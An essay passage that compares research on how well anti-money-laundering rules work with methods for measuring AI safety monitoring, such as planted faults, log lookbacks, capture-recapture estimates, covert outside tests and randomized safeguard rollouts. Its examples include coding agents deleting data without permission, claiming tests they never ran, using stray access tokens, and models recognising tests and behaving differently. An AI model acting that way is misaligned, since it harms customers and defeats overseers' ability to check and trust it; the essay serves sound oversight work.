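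FATF's grey list, which names countries with serious weaknesses, also affects payments. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that listed countries receive up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but send as many as before. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that lost inflows equal 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that only about half of the loss is recovered after a country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui state that this does not measure any reduction in laundering. Estimates in this field are also fragile. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) repeated an earlier analysis of listing and cross-border bank liabilities with fuller data, and the effect found earlier disappeared.

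*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviews the whole literature and finds no evidence that laundering has declined or become harder or more expensive. It does find evidence that the system helps police investigate criminal enterprises. There is therefore reasonable support for the second and third rows of the table, but very little for the fourth. According to *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), the review also reports that large fines have had no negative effect on banks' share prices. This may help explain why so many banks have been fined more than once.

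### Pol's case against the regime

The best-known critique of anti-money-laundering rules is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), which estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times the amount intercepted. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) brought these figures to a wider audience. Pol also complains that governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime, so they have nothing to judge their results against.

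Pol admits that the figures are uncertain because the data are "poorly validated" and the methods inconsistent. Fracassi and colleagues report other estimates of the share recovered, as high as 1.1%. But even at 1.1%, the authorities would recover only $33 billion, so the regime would still be ineffective by Pol's standard.

The stronger reply is that recovered money is the wrong measure because it leaves out deterred crime, just as a burglar alarm that scares off every burglar recovers no stolen goods. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the regime would justify its cost of $300 billion a year by preventing an amount of crime equal to about a tenth of what still happens. That doesn't seem impossible, but nobody has shown that it happens, and it would be hard to detect in the before-and-after studies.

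How much the rules deter crime also depends on how useful unlaundered money is to criminals, which *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models mathematically. A hypothetical drug dealer with $1 million in cash keeps $800,000 if launderers charge 20%. But if the dealer can spend the cash directly on cars, wages and more drugs, and the inconvenience reduces its value by only 10%, the cash is worth $900,000 unlaundered and there is no reason to launder it. Raising the launderers' fee to 40% would not deter this dealer. Deterrence should therefore work best on people who need large sums to look legitimate, such as corrupt officials buying property abroad.

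Pol's criticism is still a warning for AI. A developer could spend $50 million a year on monitoring, correct a handful of faults, and say that the real benefit was the faults it had deterred, but it would need evidence for that claim.

### Sharing specific leads

Some people who accept much of Pol's criticism think the regime works better when police tell banks what to look for. Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) began as a pilot in 2015. The National Crime Agency, the Home Office, the City of London Police, a banking trade body and a few financial institutions developed it, according to ADS's *JMLIT marks 10 years* (2025). In a typical case, investigators give vetted bank staff a suspect's name, and the banks search for accounts, payments and associates instead of having to guess about a strange transfer, as the florist's bank does.

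In the early 2020s, the National Crime Agency reported that the taskforce had supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to more than 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of £86 million. These results belong in the third row of the table and are a better measure than a count of reports. But they include cases that police would have won without the taskforce, and investigators bring it their most promising cases. The £86 million is also small compared with the £100 billion or more that the agency thinks criminals may launder through Britain each year.

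A fair test would take 200 suitable cases, share a random half with the banks, and compare the outcomes a year later. Police would not want to withhold help from the other half, but they could delay it by a few months when the banks are too busy to take every case at once.

Privacy law limits how far these arrangements can grow. British law allows banks to pass information to the National Crime Agency, and since a 2023 Act it has also protected them from some lawsuits when they warn each other about a customer, though data-protection law still applies. In the Netherlands, five banks went much further and pooled their business customers' transactions to search for patterns. The Dutch privacy regulator condemned a bill to extend the idea, calling it mass surveillance, and the banks wound down the project as new European rules sharply limited such pooling. Singapore chose a narrower design in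 2024, under which six banks share information about a customer only after the customer shows specified warning signs.

AI developers have begun to share safety information. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models and published what they found. The Forum's arrangement is more like banks warning each other than like JMLIT, because no public authority supplies the leads.

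Privacy should be less of an obstacle to sharing leads for AI developers than for banks, because a lead about a fault can describe a tool, a command or a phrase, while a lead about a bank customer has to name somebody. Privacy becomes a problem later, when the recipient searches its users' conversations for a match. Commercial caution is probably the bigger obstacle, since a developer that reports a weakness gives rivals something to use in their advertising, and competition law makes rivals nervous about talking to each other at all.

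The participants should record what happens to each lead. Suppose one developer warns ten others that agents are using access tokens they happen to find. Eight search their logs, five find cases, and three correct the fault within a month. A regulator would learn far more from those figures than from the number of meetings held or warnings sent.

### Planting faults

Banks do not know the total amount of money laundering, so they cannot calculate what share of it they catch. A developer can create some of the faults itself, so that it knows how many of those there are to find. Airports already do something similar with software that adds a picture of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the officer notices.

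For the coding agent, a small team from outside the monitoring department could prepare 40 cases and run them on the live service, using accounts that look like customers' but hold invented data. Some cases would have a model follow hidden instructions to misbehave, and others would replay a session from a real incident. The monitoring staff would know that such tests happen, but not when. The team would also need a way to call off a test before anyone responds to it by suspending the agent or alerting an authority.

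| Planted case | Number | Found | Found within a day | Acted on correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes or overwrites data without permission | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Agent tells the user it ran tests that it never ran | 20 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 22 | 21 |

The monitor and its staff found 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 53% to 83%. Halving its width would take roughly 160 cases. If staff found 33 of 40 in the next quarter, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five if the detection rate had not changed.

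The breakdown matters more than the average. Staff found 95% of the deletions but only 45% of the false statements, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even with only 20 cases of each. The company should spend its next month improving how staff detect false statements. Staff also found seven cases and then mishandled them, a problem that better detection would not fix.

The share of all cases found within a day, 55% here, is a better measure of speed than the average detection time for the 28 detected cases. That average would leave out the 12 cases nobody found, so a monitor that missed every slow, difficult case would look fast.

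The developer can use the result to estimate how many real faults it misses. If staff confirm 14 real faults of these kinds in a month and usually find 70% of them, there were probably about 20 in total, with a range of 17 to 26 across the interval. This estimate is reliable only if real faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones. The interval accounts for chance variation in a sample of 40, but not for a team planting faults that were too easy to find.

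A planted test also covers only faults that someone has imagined. If the team had never thought of an agent picking up a stray access token, staff could find all 40 cases and still miss another incident like the one at PocketOS. The test doesn't show whether monitoring reduces harm to customers, and it shows how often real faults occur only with that further assumption about difficulty. A model that recognises the invented data may behave differently, so replayed sessions are more reliable for testing the monitor than for learning about the model.

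### Lookbacks

A lookback like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach also shows how the monitor performed on real faults before anyone knew to look for them.

Suppose the coding agent's staff discover the stray-token fault in June, search 90 days of logs and find 60 earlier cases. The monitor had flagged 21 of them at the time, and staff had closed six of those as harmless. So the monitor caught 35% of the cases, and the company acted on 25%. These figures are more believable than the results of a planted test because the cases are real. But staff can find only the kinds of cases they know how to describe, and only in logs the company has kept. Deleting conversations quickly protects privacy but limits how far back a lookback can go.

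A company with two separate ways of finding faults can estimate how many it has missed. Suppose that in one quarter the monitor finds 40 faults, customers complain about 30, and 12 faults appear on both lists. Customers complained about 12 of the monitor's 40 faults, or 30%. If they complained about 30% of all faults, their 30 complaints imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 58 different faults, so about 42 were never found.

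Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two lists are independent, and here they probably are not. An incident such as a deleted database is easy for both the monitor and the customer to detect, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. The company should treat 42 as a minimum.

### Unannounced tests by outsiders

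A company that tests its own monitoring by planting faults can choose faults that are easy to catch. American airport screeners had practised for years on test images inserted into their X-ray displays, yet in 2015 undercover inspectors got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results.

Outsiders could copy the design of *Global Shell Games*. They would open 200 ordinary accounts on a coding agent service and ask the agent in each one to clear out old files. In a randomly chosen half of the accounts, the folder would contain what looks like a company's live customer database. In the other half, it would contain a copy labelled as test data. They would then record whether the agent asked for approval, whether the host blocked the deletion, and whether anyone contacted the account's owner. If the host treats both halves alike, it is not applying its risk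 tiers in practice.

A developer may try to recognise testers. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test, and researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road. Testers should therefore pay like other customers, vary their accounts and keep the test dates secret. They also need permission in advance, because a company's terms of use may forbid such testing and a tester could lose the account before finishing.

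Testing a model with only a customer's access has limits. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only one limited to querying the model as a customer would, without its weights or training data. Unannounced tests are good at showing that a service misbehaves or that nobody responds, but they are poor at explaining why, so someone with access to the logs has to investigate the cause.

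### Whether harm falls

AI companies can measure the fourth row of the table better than banks can, because they can introduce a safeguard in stages and choose at random who gets it first. Suppose the coding agent's developer wants to test whether a new approval step prevents wrongful deletions. It gives the step to a randomly chosen half of its customers and makes the other half wait a month. Each half runs a million sessions a day. At the earlier rate of five serious cases per million sessions, the waiting half should have about 150 cases that month. If the half with the approval step has 100, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

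The developer should count cases from complaints and the state of customers' files, not from the monitor's alerts, because a safeguard that changes what the monitor can detect would distort the result. The developer should also stop the trial early if the benefit becomes obvious. Making some customers wait is hard to defend if the safeguard is ready for everyone and almost certainly works. But companies often release changes gradually anyway, and choosing the order at random takes little extra work.

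Such a trial works for harms that customers notice within weeks. To measure dependency on a companion chatbot, the developer would have to survey users for months, and many would drop out. The trial also cannot track people who leave. If a new check drives fraudsters from one company's agent to another's, the first company will record a large fall in harm, just as the Scottish registrations fell, even though victims lose as much as before. An authority could detect this shift only by comparing figures from several companies, and it would still miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model.
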